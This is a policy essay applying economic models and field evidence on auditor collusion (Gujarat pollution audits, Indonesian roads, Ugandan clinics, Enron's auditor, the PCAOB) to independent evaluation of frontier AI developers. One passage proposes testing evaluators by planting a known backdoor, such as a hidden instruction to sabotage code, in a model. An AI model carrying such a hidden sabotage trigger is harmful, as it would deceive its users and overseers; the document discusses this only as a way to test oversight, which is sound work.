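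Adding overseers does not reliably help either. If several superiors share the profit equally, each bears the full cost of her own investigation but gets only part of the benefit. Whether the group learns more than a single superior would depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. With quadratic costs the group learns less, but if costs rise very steeply beyond a certain point, several superiors who each investigate a little learn more. The second case seems plausible for AI evaluation, where biology and computer security require different specialists, but somebody must then assign each evaluator its own subject so that none can leave the work to the others.

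### What silence is worth to an auditor

A board or regulator that cannot investigate a developer itself sends someone who can. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines what happens when that person can make a deal with the people under investigation. Its model has a principal who wants information, an agent who has it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The paper's central theme is that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce its efficiency, including supervisors' effort and communication within the hierarchy.

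A simple version of the condition for honest reporting needs four quantities. Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault at a developer. Let F be what it keeps by staying silent, which may be future fees from that developer rather than a bribe. Let q be the chance that somebody exposes the concealment, P the penalty if that happens, and R any reward for reporting. Silence is worth F − qP on average and honesty is worth R, so the auditor reports the fault if

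R + qP > F.

Suppose the future fees are worth $2 million, the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty is $10 million and there is no reward. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the auditor can expect to gain $1.5 million by staying silent. To make honesty worthwhile, a regulator could raise the penalty above $40 million, raise the chance of exposure above 20%, or offer a reward of more than $1.5 million. It could also reduce F by having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor, which economists have tested in a field experiment in India.

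The developer may be willing to offer much more than the ordinary fee. If an honest report would delay a release and cost the developer $100 million, it gains from any deal that costs less than that. The limit is slightly lower if the fault may come out anyway. A small evaluator that could pay at most $10 million in damages would profit from staying silent for a larger sum, even if exposure were certain. Fines on auditors cannot solve this when the audited company is thousands of times richer. Prison, loss of a licence and public disgrace can still work, because they do not depend on how much money the auditor has.

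Punishing the developer more severely does not necessarily help. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who use an auditor's reports to set the pay of a manager who knows more than they do. A harsher punishment raises the bribe the manager is prepared to offer, and so the cost of keeping the auditor honest. In the AI example, a $50 million fine for the developer would raise the most it could sensibly offer from about $100 million to about $150 million. The fine would also give the developer a stronger reason to avoid the fault, and Kofman and Lawarrée find that auditors are useful only if the manager's liability is high. A legislature that raises fines on developers would therefore do well to strengthen the checks on auditors too.

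Kofman and Lawarrée also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may send the external auditor at random. Random checks are also attractive for AI, because they cost less than permanent ones and the developer cannot prepare for a particular date. But they assume that the external auditor is honest, so their result cannot show that an outside AI auditor will be honest.

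### Setting two auditors against each other

Three years later, the same economists dropped the assumption of an honest outsider in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996). They send two supervisors at once and have each check the other. This avoids an endless chain in which each corruptible supervisor needs another to check them.

Say the agent has $10 million to lose from a truthful report. He can offer each supervisor at most $5 million, since he needs both to lie. The principal promises $6 million to a supervisor who exposes the other's lie and imposes a penalty worth $6 million on the liar. In millions of dollars, with supervisor A's payoff before supervisor B's, the outcomes are:

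| | B tells the truth | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| A tells the truth | 0, 0 | 6, −1 |
| A lies | −1, 6 | 5, 5 |

Supervisors A and B each do better by telling the truth, whatever the other does, so both report honestly, the agent pays no bribes, and the principal never has to pay the reward. In general, the penalty must be at least as large as the bribe, and the reward must be larger than the bribe. These conditions are much less demanding than the $40 million penalty in the single-auditor example, because a lie by one supervisor is certain to be exposed if the other tells the truth.

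Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether the principal could prevent collusion while sending the second only occasionally. He can if he sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second, without letting the agent know whether he has done so. Always telling the supervisors who went first, or never telling them, does not prevent collusion. A supervisor who knows he is second knows that the first has already taken a bribe. He can claim the reward for exposing it, so he will demand a larger bribe than the agent, having already paid one, can profitably offer.

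AI oversight does not meet this scheme's conditions well. The two supervisors must not communicate, and Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely if they play the game repeatedly. There are perhaps a few dozen evaluators in the world, and their staff know one another and will meet again at the next developer. Even so, a developer would probably find it harder to silence two auditors who may each be checking the other.

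### Auditors with few clients

*Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, examines the value of a client's future business. It defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. An auditor who finds half of all breaches and reports 60% of those reports 30% of all breaches. Better access to the company improves discovery, and reporting depends on the auditor's independence from the client.

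DeAngelo argued that an auditor who already knows a client's systems can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, and that switching would cost the client money. The auditor therefore expects to earn more from this client than the work costs, and the client can threaten to take those earnings away. But an auditor caught keeping quiet about one client's problems also risks its earnings from the others. Those earnings act as collateral for its honesty, so an auditor with many clients should be harder for any one of them to sway.

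A simpler calculation than DeAngelo's gives a rule of thumb. Suppose a client provides a share s of an auditor's earnings and leaves if the auditor reports a fault. Reporting the fault then leaves the auditor with 1 − s of its earnings. If the auditor conceals the fault, it loses all its clients if someone exposes the concealment, which happens with probability q, and otherwise keeps all its earnings. Concealing the fault therefore leaves it with 1 − q of its earnings on average. The auditor earns more by reporting the fault if the chance of exposure is greater than the client's share of its earnings (q > s).

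An accounting firm with 200 clients of equal size meets this condition if its chance of exposure is above 0.5%. An AI auditor that earned its income equally from five frontier developers would need a chance above 20%, and one that earned half its income from a single developer would need a chance above 50%. There are too few frontier developers for an auditor to become safe just by adding more of them as clients. It could also audit smaller AI companies or work in other industries, as large accounting firms do, or it could be funded another way, for example through a fund that all developers must pay into.

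If s is measured in access rather than income, it can be high even for an evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR, especially once the evaluator has spent months learning one company's internal tools.

DeAngelo's argument also assumes that other clients will leave a disgraced auditor. Listed companies have a reason to, because investors discount accounts signed by a discredited firm. An AI developer has a similar reason only if regulators, insurers or customers care who checked its models. If none of them do, a reputation for leniency might attract business, and the auditor's other clients would not serve as collateral. The firm's incentives may also differ from those of its partners, since a client that brings in little of a large firm's income may make up most of one partner's work.

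### Who audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", which raises the question of who would audit that body. Bendor and Swistak (2024) prove in *On Accountability and Hierarchy* that if everyone answers to somebody, some of the lines of review must run in a circle.

The model represents an organisation as a set of people, with an arrow from each reviewer to each person she reviews. Nobody may review himself, and the arrows must connect everyone into one network. If everyone has a reviewer, a finite organisation must contain a cycle of reviewers. The proof starts with any member and moves to someone who reviews her, then to someone who reviews that reviewer, and so on. Because the number of members is finite, this walk must eventually return to someone it has already passed, and the people in between form a cycle. Only an infinite organisation could avoid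 this, with member 2 reviewing member 1, member 3 reviewing member 2, and so on for ever.

A pure hierarchy has at least one person at the top whom nobody reviews, and adding a layer above that person only changes who goes unreviewed. Bendor and Swistak observe that monarchies used to avoid this problem by making the king answer to God.

A cycle of review may not protect the people outside it. If Caesar reviews Pompey, Pompey reviews Crassus and Crassus reviews Caesar, the three can still exploit everyone else in Rome. Bendor and Swistak call such a group an oligarchy if its members review everyone outside it, directly or through others, and nobody outside reviews any of them. Their stronger theorem states that an organisation has neither an oligarchy nor a single unaccountable ruler exactly when a cycle of review links every pair of its members. To prove this, we can start with any member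 and add her reviewers, their reviewers and so on until there is nobody left to add. No outsider reviews anyone in the resulting group. If the group is the whole organisation whichever member we start with, then any two people review each other, directly or through others. If it is ever smaller, it contains either rulers who answer only to one another or a ruler who answers to nobody.

For AI, this means that having two accreditation bodies inspect each other would not settle who audits the auditors, because accountability has to extend beyond experts. An accreditation body might review evaluators and answer to a ministry, whose ministers answer to voters. Voters, including the developer's own staff, answer to courts and police for breaking the law, and those institutions answer to elected government. A developer's right to appeal an evaluator's finding creates a shorter loop of accountability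 between the two.

When politicians review AI evaluators, experts answer to people who know less than they do. Bendor and Swistak use the term "Weberian tension", after the sociologist Max Weber, for cases where a reviewer lacks some specialty of the person she reviews. They show that an organisation under a single head can avoid such tensions only if someone there has mastered every specialty of everyone else. An organisation that has several distinct kinds of specialists and no such tensions is always an oligarchy, with at least one specialist of each kind at the top. Evaluators who insist that only fellow specialists may judge them are in effect asking for a guild. Politicians often do not understand AI, but that alone does not justify exempting evaluators from review, since politicians also oversee generals and epidemiologists without fully understanding their work.

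Bendor and Swistak point out that an amateur can review the director of a veterans' hospital more competently than the head of the State Department, because there is better information on how the hospital performs. AI evaluators are more like the State Department, because their performance is hard to judge. If an evaluator approves ten models and none causes a disaster, it may have been careful or lucky.

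The theorem covers only whether reviews take place. It uses the same arrow for an annual inspection and for an impeachment power that Congress hardly ever uses, and it leaves out corruption. If a developer approves the members of an evaluator's team and the evaluator examines the developer, the two form a valid cycle. But the arrangement is bad by the collusion condition, because the company under examination controls much of what the evaluator gains by staying silent. The longer route through a ministry and voters is slower, but the developer has to win over more people.

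### Motives, peers and uncertain findings

The collusion models mostly assume that every supervisor will take the better offer. But many people who evaluate AI do so because they worry about it, and could earn more at the companies they test. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, partly account for this by assuming that some auditors are honest and that the principal cannot tell which. Deterring collusion is then expensive, because honest auditors collect the reward too. If one auditor in ten would hide a fault for $2 million, a principal who pays all ten that amount for reporting spends $20 million to prevent one concealment. Tolerating some corruption may be cheaper, although the dishonest auditors then make audits a weaker deterrent.

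Dividing auditors into honest and dishonest leaves out the more likely case of an evaluator with mixed motives. She may want the truth published but also want her organisation to be invited back, be fond of the engineers she works with, and hope to influence the company from inside. She would refuse any bribe but might still soften a paragraph of her report. The condition R + qP > F can include these motives only if someone assigns them numerical values, and nobody has good estimates.

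Reputation among peers is also hard to include in these models. If an evaluator's colleagues at other organisations would despise her for a dishonest report, she faces a penalty that isn't in any contract. But if those colleagues also depend on developers for access, they may come to see restraint in criticising developers as professional. Repeated contact can support either norm, and a model of a single audit cannot predict which will develop.

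The most serious gap concerns what an auditor knows, because in the model with two supervisors each learns the truth without error and can prove it. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* distinguishes such hard information, such as an experimental result, from soft information, such as a subjective assessment. A recording of a model helping to plan an attack is hard information, but the judgement that a model is safe because two weeks of testing found nothing is largely soft, and two honest evaluators can disagree about it.

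Penalties that deter evaluators from hiding findings can do harm when findings are uncertain. Suppose an honest evaluator's tests miss three dangerous models in ten, and a regulator cannot distinguish a miss from a cover-up. The $40 million penalty from the earlier example, with its 5% chance of exposure, would cost this evaluator an average of $600,000 for every dangerous model it tested. The evaluator could respond by testing more thoroughly, by reporting nearly every model as dangerous, or by refusing to test the models most likely to be dangerous. Rewarding one evaluator for contradicting another also punishes honest mistakes.

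## Field experiments on auditors and public monitoring

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested several of the models' remedies for collusion together, on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Other researchers have tested whether the public can do the monitoring instead, on village roads in Indonesia and in health clinics in Uganda. Each study assigned the new arrangement at random.

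### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to send a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. The scheme was strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for false reports.

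Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

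The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in the audit years 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- Assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Payment: a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a small profit.
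- Back-checks: engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at the same spots, unannounced, for a random 20% of readings. The colleges could not audit plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- Bonuses, in the second year only: the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

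The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of the back-checks, which puts all pollutants on one scale. Near the end of the second year, they also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

False reporting was clearest in the readings for particulate matter from boiler chimneys. Auditors who wanted to pass a plant without attracting attention would report a figure just under the legal limit. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

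| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as above the limit, while back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, presumably because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

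Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reformed system. Any tendency for more honest firms to volunteer for the reformed system therefore can't alone explain the difference in reporting.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed audit system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board's penalties. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% above the limit. A plant moderately over the limit was therefore unlikely to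 face these penalties even if its audit report was accurate.

This result is less secure than the one on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues prefer the uncapped estimate because those plants had a record of violations. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

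### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the treatment group received all the reforms at once, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they expected some to fail alone. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the client. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. An auditor assigned by the regulator but paid the old price still cannot afford to take the measurements.

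Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began in January, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This jump is decent evidence that the bonuses affected reporting. It is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers also reassigned auditors that January, and the number of audit firms working at reformed plants rose from 18 to 27.

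The back-checks may also have mattered by themselves, though the evidence for this is weaker. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients there was back-checked, which suggests they realised it could happen again.

The higher fee seems to have worked mainly by helping to cover the cost of a real audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who started taking real measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the fee had risen by only 21,000. The Gujarat results therefore offer little support for raising auditors' pay to help them resist temptation, and more for setting fees that cover the cost of a real audit.

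### Government audits and village meetings in Indonesia

Most of the Gujarat reform concerned the terms on which auditors worked. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, instead varied how likely an audit was and compared this with giving ordinary people a larger role in monitoring. He studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically around $8,800. Local officials could steal by inflating the price or quantity of materials, or by billing the programme for villagers' unpaid work.

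Before construction began, Olken told some villages that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. In other villages, the chance of an audit remained about 4%. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked embarrassment and having to return the money in public.

Separately, he tried to strengthen the meetings at which officials accounted for their spending. These were open to all, but usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, mostly from the village elite. In some villages his team distributed hundreds of invitations, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others it added an anonymous comment form and summarised the answers at the meeting.

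To measure theft, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during honest construction. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical project. The invitations and comment forms had much smaller average effects, which Olken could not distinguish from zero. He had thought extra audits might only give auditors more chances to take a share of the stolen money. If some did, this did not cancel the benefit.

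Even so, almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found proof that would convict anyone. Officials in those villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which may mean they replaced some of the theft with favouritism.

Inviting the public to participate substantially reduced missing labour payments but had no effect on missing materials, even though materials made up about three-quarters of spending. A labourer knows whether he was paid and has good reason to complain if he wasn't. A thin layer of gravel harms each villager only slightly, so each can leave the complaining to someone else.

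The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out. When the forms went through the village government, the elite could direct them to its own supporters, a small example of the local capture that Bardhan and Mookherjee modelled.

### Patients as monitors in Uganda

The best-known evidence for public monitoring comes from *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009). Local nonprofits in rural Uganda held two rounds of village meetings to involve people more in the state of their health services and help them hold health workers to account. A year later, these communities were monitoring their clinics more closely, and more people were using the clinics. Children weighed more, and fewer died before the age of five. In *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018) reanalysed the data and confirmed the changes in health workers' behaviour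 and clinic use, but were more guarded about other results.

A much larger trial copied the design as closely as it could. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, followed 187 health centres in 16 districts. Half of the centres, chosen at random, received a programme that began in 2014:

1. Facilitators gave residents and staff a report card that compared their centre with the district average.
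2. The two groups met separately, and each drew up a plan.
3. They then met together and agreed on a "social contract", and facilitators returned every six months to see whether anyone was keeping to it.

Twenty months later, residents were not monitoring or pressing health workers any more than residents elsewhere. They did not use the centres more, and their children were no healthier and no less likely to die. Treatment quality and patients' satisfaction had improved, but only by 0.07 and 0.08 standard deviations. The trial was large enough to rule out even quite small effects on monitoring, the use of health centres and child mortality.

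Raffler and colleagues think the results differ mainly because Uganda had changed. When the earlier programme began in 2004, 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five. By 2014 the number had fallen to 59. If many sick people stay away from clinics, a campaign that gets them to go can save lives even if the staff work no harder. A campaign can achieve less once most people who need a clinic already use one.

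They have some evidence for this. In their own trial, child mortality did fall around the health centres where it had been high at the start. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where 145 of every 1,000 children were dying, increased the use of clinics and reduced deaths without any sign of greater pressure from citizens. Programmes in Indonesia and Tanzania, where child mortality was much lower, had no measurable effect. But there are only a few studies, and the countries differ in many other ways.

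Chance may also explain part of the gap, since small trials produce exaggerated results more often than large ones. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, a summary by a research network that promotes such experiments, lists only 75 dispensaries for Björkman and Svensson's research, including a follow-up evaluation. Poor attendance is a less convincing explanation. Fewer than one in five households in the later trial had heard of the meetings, but the meetings in the earlier trial had also reached only about 6% of households directly.

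The patients put no pressure on anyone because the report card showed that their centre was doing badly but not whose fault it was. A nurse could blame the ministry for missing drugs, and she was often right. Patients also had no way to punish a nurse who was at fault. Ribot would have expected information without that power to achieve little.

Where local health officials, who have authority over health workers, attended the meetings, treatment quality improved nearly twice as much. The officials chose whether to attend, so the difference may partly reflect where they went. But it fits the Indonesian result, where the threat of an official audit achieved more than wider participation.

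### Choosing whom to inspect

The back-checks in Gujarat were random, so auditors could not predict which of their readings a college would repeat. Inspectors, however, can do better by choosing some of their targets themselves. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and her co-authors, reports a second experiment, run at the same time, in which the pollution board inspected some plants more often than usual but its staff could not choose where the extra visits went. Compliance improved only slightly. When the staff chose their own targets, they found more of the extreme polluters, and those were the plants that the board punished severely enough to change their behaviour.

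Random checks are therefore a good way to keep auditors accurate, because an auditor who cannot predict them has to be careful everywhere. An inspector's suspicions are very useful for finding the worst offenders, but discretion also lets a corrupt inspector avoid inspecting his friends. A regulator therefore probably wants some random visits and some that inspectors choose. An AI evaluator who may run only tests fixed in advance loses the same advantage that Gujarat's inspectors did, because she cannot follow up on something odd she notices during the evaluation.

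### How far the results carry over to AI

The experiments in India and Indonesia depended on being able to check the truth later at modest cost. A college could return to the same wastewater outlet, and an engineer could dig up a piece of road. Some claims about AI can also be checked later. If an evaluator reports that a model answered 12 of 100 dangerous biology questions, another evaluator can ask the same questions, provided the developer keeps that version of the model available with the same safeguards.

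No physical test, such as a core sample, can verify the claim that a model will never act against its developer's wishes. A bonus for accuracy on such questions would reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever checks their work, and a cautious evaluator could earn it by repeating the prevailing view.

Back-checks also need a second competent auditor. Gujarat had engineering colleges with the right equipment and no stake in the market, though Duflo and colleagues warned that even these back-checkers might start colluding with auditors in the long run. AI evaluators compete with each other for the same access. A government institute could check their work if it had enough specialists and developers were required to give it access.

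Random assignment is harder with few companies, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Frequent reassignment would also waste what an embedded evaluator had learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about each client. The client still would not choose its auditor, but a longer assignment would give the two more time to grow close.

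The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. AI developers would have less reason to change if accurate reports on them went to a body without comparable powers. The regulator's severe penalties also fell mostly on extreme violators, so moderate violators changed little. A law that punishes only the gravest AI safety failures might likewise do little to prevent lesser ones.

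Developers could also move their risks out of the auditor's sight, as village officials may have done when they hired relatives. If audits cover only publicly available models, a developer might run its riskiest systems internally for longer.

Most members of the public are in the same position as the villagers with the thin gravel, or a worse one, because they cannot see a developer's work at all. A developer's employees are more like the unpaid labourers, because they know when management has skipped a safety test, though they may not personally lose anything by it. The comment form results suggest that employees should be able to report such things without going through management.

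Testing auditors with planted faults may suit AI better than repeating their measurements. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever employs the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have a known fault built into a model, such as a hidden instruction to sabotage certain code, and ask evaluators to examine the model. The regulator would already know the right answer, so it wouldn't need a second evaluator's judgement. The test works only if evaluators can't tell the planted case from a real one, and it covers only faults that somebody has already thought of.

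## The record of auditors and inspectors in other industries

The field experiments followed auditors for only a year or two, but accountants, factory inspectors and bank examiners have worked under comparable rules for decades. Their record also includes what happened when governments lost patience with the overseers. Little of this evidence is experimental, and the best-known episodes are single cases that drew attention because something went badly wrong.

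### Arthur Andersen at Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Andersen staff worked permanently in Enron's headquarters, and the firm had earlier taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

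In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They were uneasy about its accounting but noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Andersen soon took Carl Bass off the account after Enron complained about him. Bass was an in-house specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods.

Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By the rule of thumb from DeAngelo's argument, even a small chance of exposure should therefore have made Andersen report what it saw. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, had far more to lose than the firm did, because Enron was the centre of his career.

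A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had nearly ceased to exist. DeAngelo was therefore right that a disgraced auditor can lose all its other clients, but that risk did not keep Andersen honest.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Andersen as a warning about evaluators who depend on AI companies for income. That is a fair reading, though we can't tell from one case whether the consulting fees caused the failure. Andersen also let the team on the account override the firm's specialists, and it might have done the same for a large client that bought only audits.

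### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and its inspectors

American auditors had regulated themselves for more than 50 years, as *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2017) recounts, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act made five main changes:

- It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.
- It gave the hiring, pay and supervision of the auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers.
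- It required the lead partner to leave a client after five years.
- It required auditors to give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Smaller companies later obtained an exemption.
- It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors.

The audited company still pays for its audit, but the act moved control of that spending from managers to independent directors, on the theory that the directors have less reason to want a lenient auditor.

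The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and sets auditing standards. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others every three years. Its inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky and usually read only the riskier parts of each, so the share of faulty audits they find does not measure the quality of a firm's average audit. They check whether the auditor collected enough evidence for its opinion. An auditor therefore cannot satisfy them just by issuing harsher opinions.

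The board can fine and censure auditors, order a firm to change its procedures, revoke its registration, or bar an individual from auditing listed companies. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 33 cases about the conduct of audits in 2025, with fines totaling $17.6 million. Nearly one in five of the firms involved lost its registration, at least temporarily. The law requires the board to keep these proceedings confidential until they end, so investors may rely on an auditor for years without knowing it is under investigation.

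### Whether the inspections improve audits

The effect of PCAOB inspections is hard to measure within the United States because every firm that audits a listed company is subject to them, which leaves no uninspected group for comparison. Foreign companies listed in the United States also need an auditor that the PCAOB may inspect, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed access. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients appeared to manipulate earnings less. These differences held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

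This is fairly good evidence of a causal effect, because the governments' refusals had little to do with the quality of any particular audit. However, countries that kept inspectors out may also have changed in other ways during the same years.

*Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined companies in 55 countries that used PCAOB-registered auditors but were not listed in the United States. An audit firm's first inspection improved its audits of these companies too, which suggests that the firm had changed its general practice. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used differences in when audit firms were inspected. It found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once a company's auditor had been inspected, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures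 more.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) compares American audit firms that received harsher inspection reports with those that received milder ones. In 2010 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) told its inspectors to concentrate on internal controls, because regulators suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. The study covers 13,933 opinions on internal controls for the fiscal years 2010 to 2013, about 85% of them from the four largest firms. For each firm, DeFond and Lennox calculated the share of inspected audits that inspectors had criticised for poor work on internal controls. They then examined the firm's opinions up to its next inspection report, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for trends that affected all of them.

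Audit firms gave more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised their audits. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for a firm with few criticised audits (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% for one with many (the 90th). The criticised firms also became more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts really were wrong, which suggests that they had not simply become harsher with everyone. Audit fees rose as well, which suggests extra work, although the increase was statistically significant only among firms that the board inspects every year. The inspection reports were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment, but a general trend cannot explain the changes.

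The improvement started from a low level. Among clients of the four largest firms whose accounts later needed correcting, the share that received an adverse opinion on their controls fell from 19.9% in 2005 to 3.8% in 2010, then recovered to 9.0% in 2013. In 2013, auditors at these firms still approved the controls of about nine in ten clients whose accounts were wrong. The share fell while the board was already inspecting firms, and it kept falling after 2007, when the board replaced an expensive auditing standard with a cheaper one.

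In the published version of the study (2017), DeFond and Lennox acknowledge that earlier research had found little evidence that inspections improve American audits. Auditors told interviewers that inspectors' criticisms mostly reflected differences in professional judgement, a claim the board denies. DeFond and Lennox also cite a finding that American audit firms do not lose significant market share after a bad inspection report. If clients don't care, the pressure has to come from sanctions and from inside the firm, where bad reports harm an auditor's pay and chances of promotion.

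### Who oversees the board

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, appoints and removes the board's members and approves its standards and budget (Ho, *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*). Under the original act, the SEC could remove a member only for good cause. A campaign group called the Free Enterprise Fund challenged this arrangement, together with a small Nevada accounting firm that the board had criticised.

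In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled for the challengers by five votes to four in Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB. The SEC could not dismiss board members at will, and the Court assumed that the president could not dismiss SEC commissioners at will either. The Court reasoned that the president could not be held responsible for officials he could not control. It struck down the limit on the SEC's power to dismiss board members, so the SEC can now dismiss them without giving a reason, but left the rest of the board's structure intact.

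SEC chairs of both parties have used this power. Gary Gensler, a Biden appointee, fired the board's chair in 2021 (Bloomberg Government, *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*). In July 2025 his successor, Paul Atkins, forced out Erica Williams, who had led the board since 2022. In January 2026 Atkins replaced more members, including two whose terms had not expired, one of which ran until October 2027 (CFO Brew, *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members*, 2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY (SEC, 2026), one of the four firms the board inspects most closely.

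The SEC (2026) cut the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) budget for the year by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and its chair's pay by 52%. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’* puts the reductions at $6 million for inspections and $4 million for enforcement. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. It has also reorganised its enforcement staff into new units. Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026), in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, list five, including the Super Intelligence Unit.

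Enforcement slowed sharply after Williams left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research counts 33 audit cases for that year, of which the board completed 28 before she left and five after. Her tenure had been unusually active, with 76% of all the fines the board had ever imposed for audit failures, so some decline was likely under almost any successor. It is too early to tell whether audits have become worse.

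Atkins defends close control of the budget as a check on the board's considerable authority over audit firms and on the costs it imposes on business. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so they have a legitimate interest in how it spends the money. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that the SEC has also set up its own group to pursue auditors, so part of the board's work may be moving to the SEC. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) describes Logothetis's plan to reassess the inspection programme and possibly give automation a larger role.

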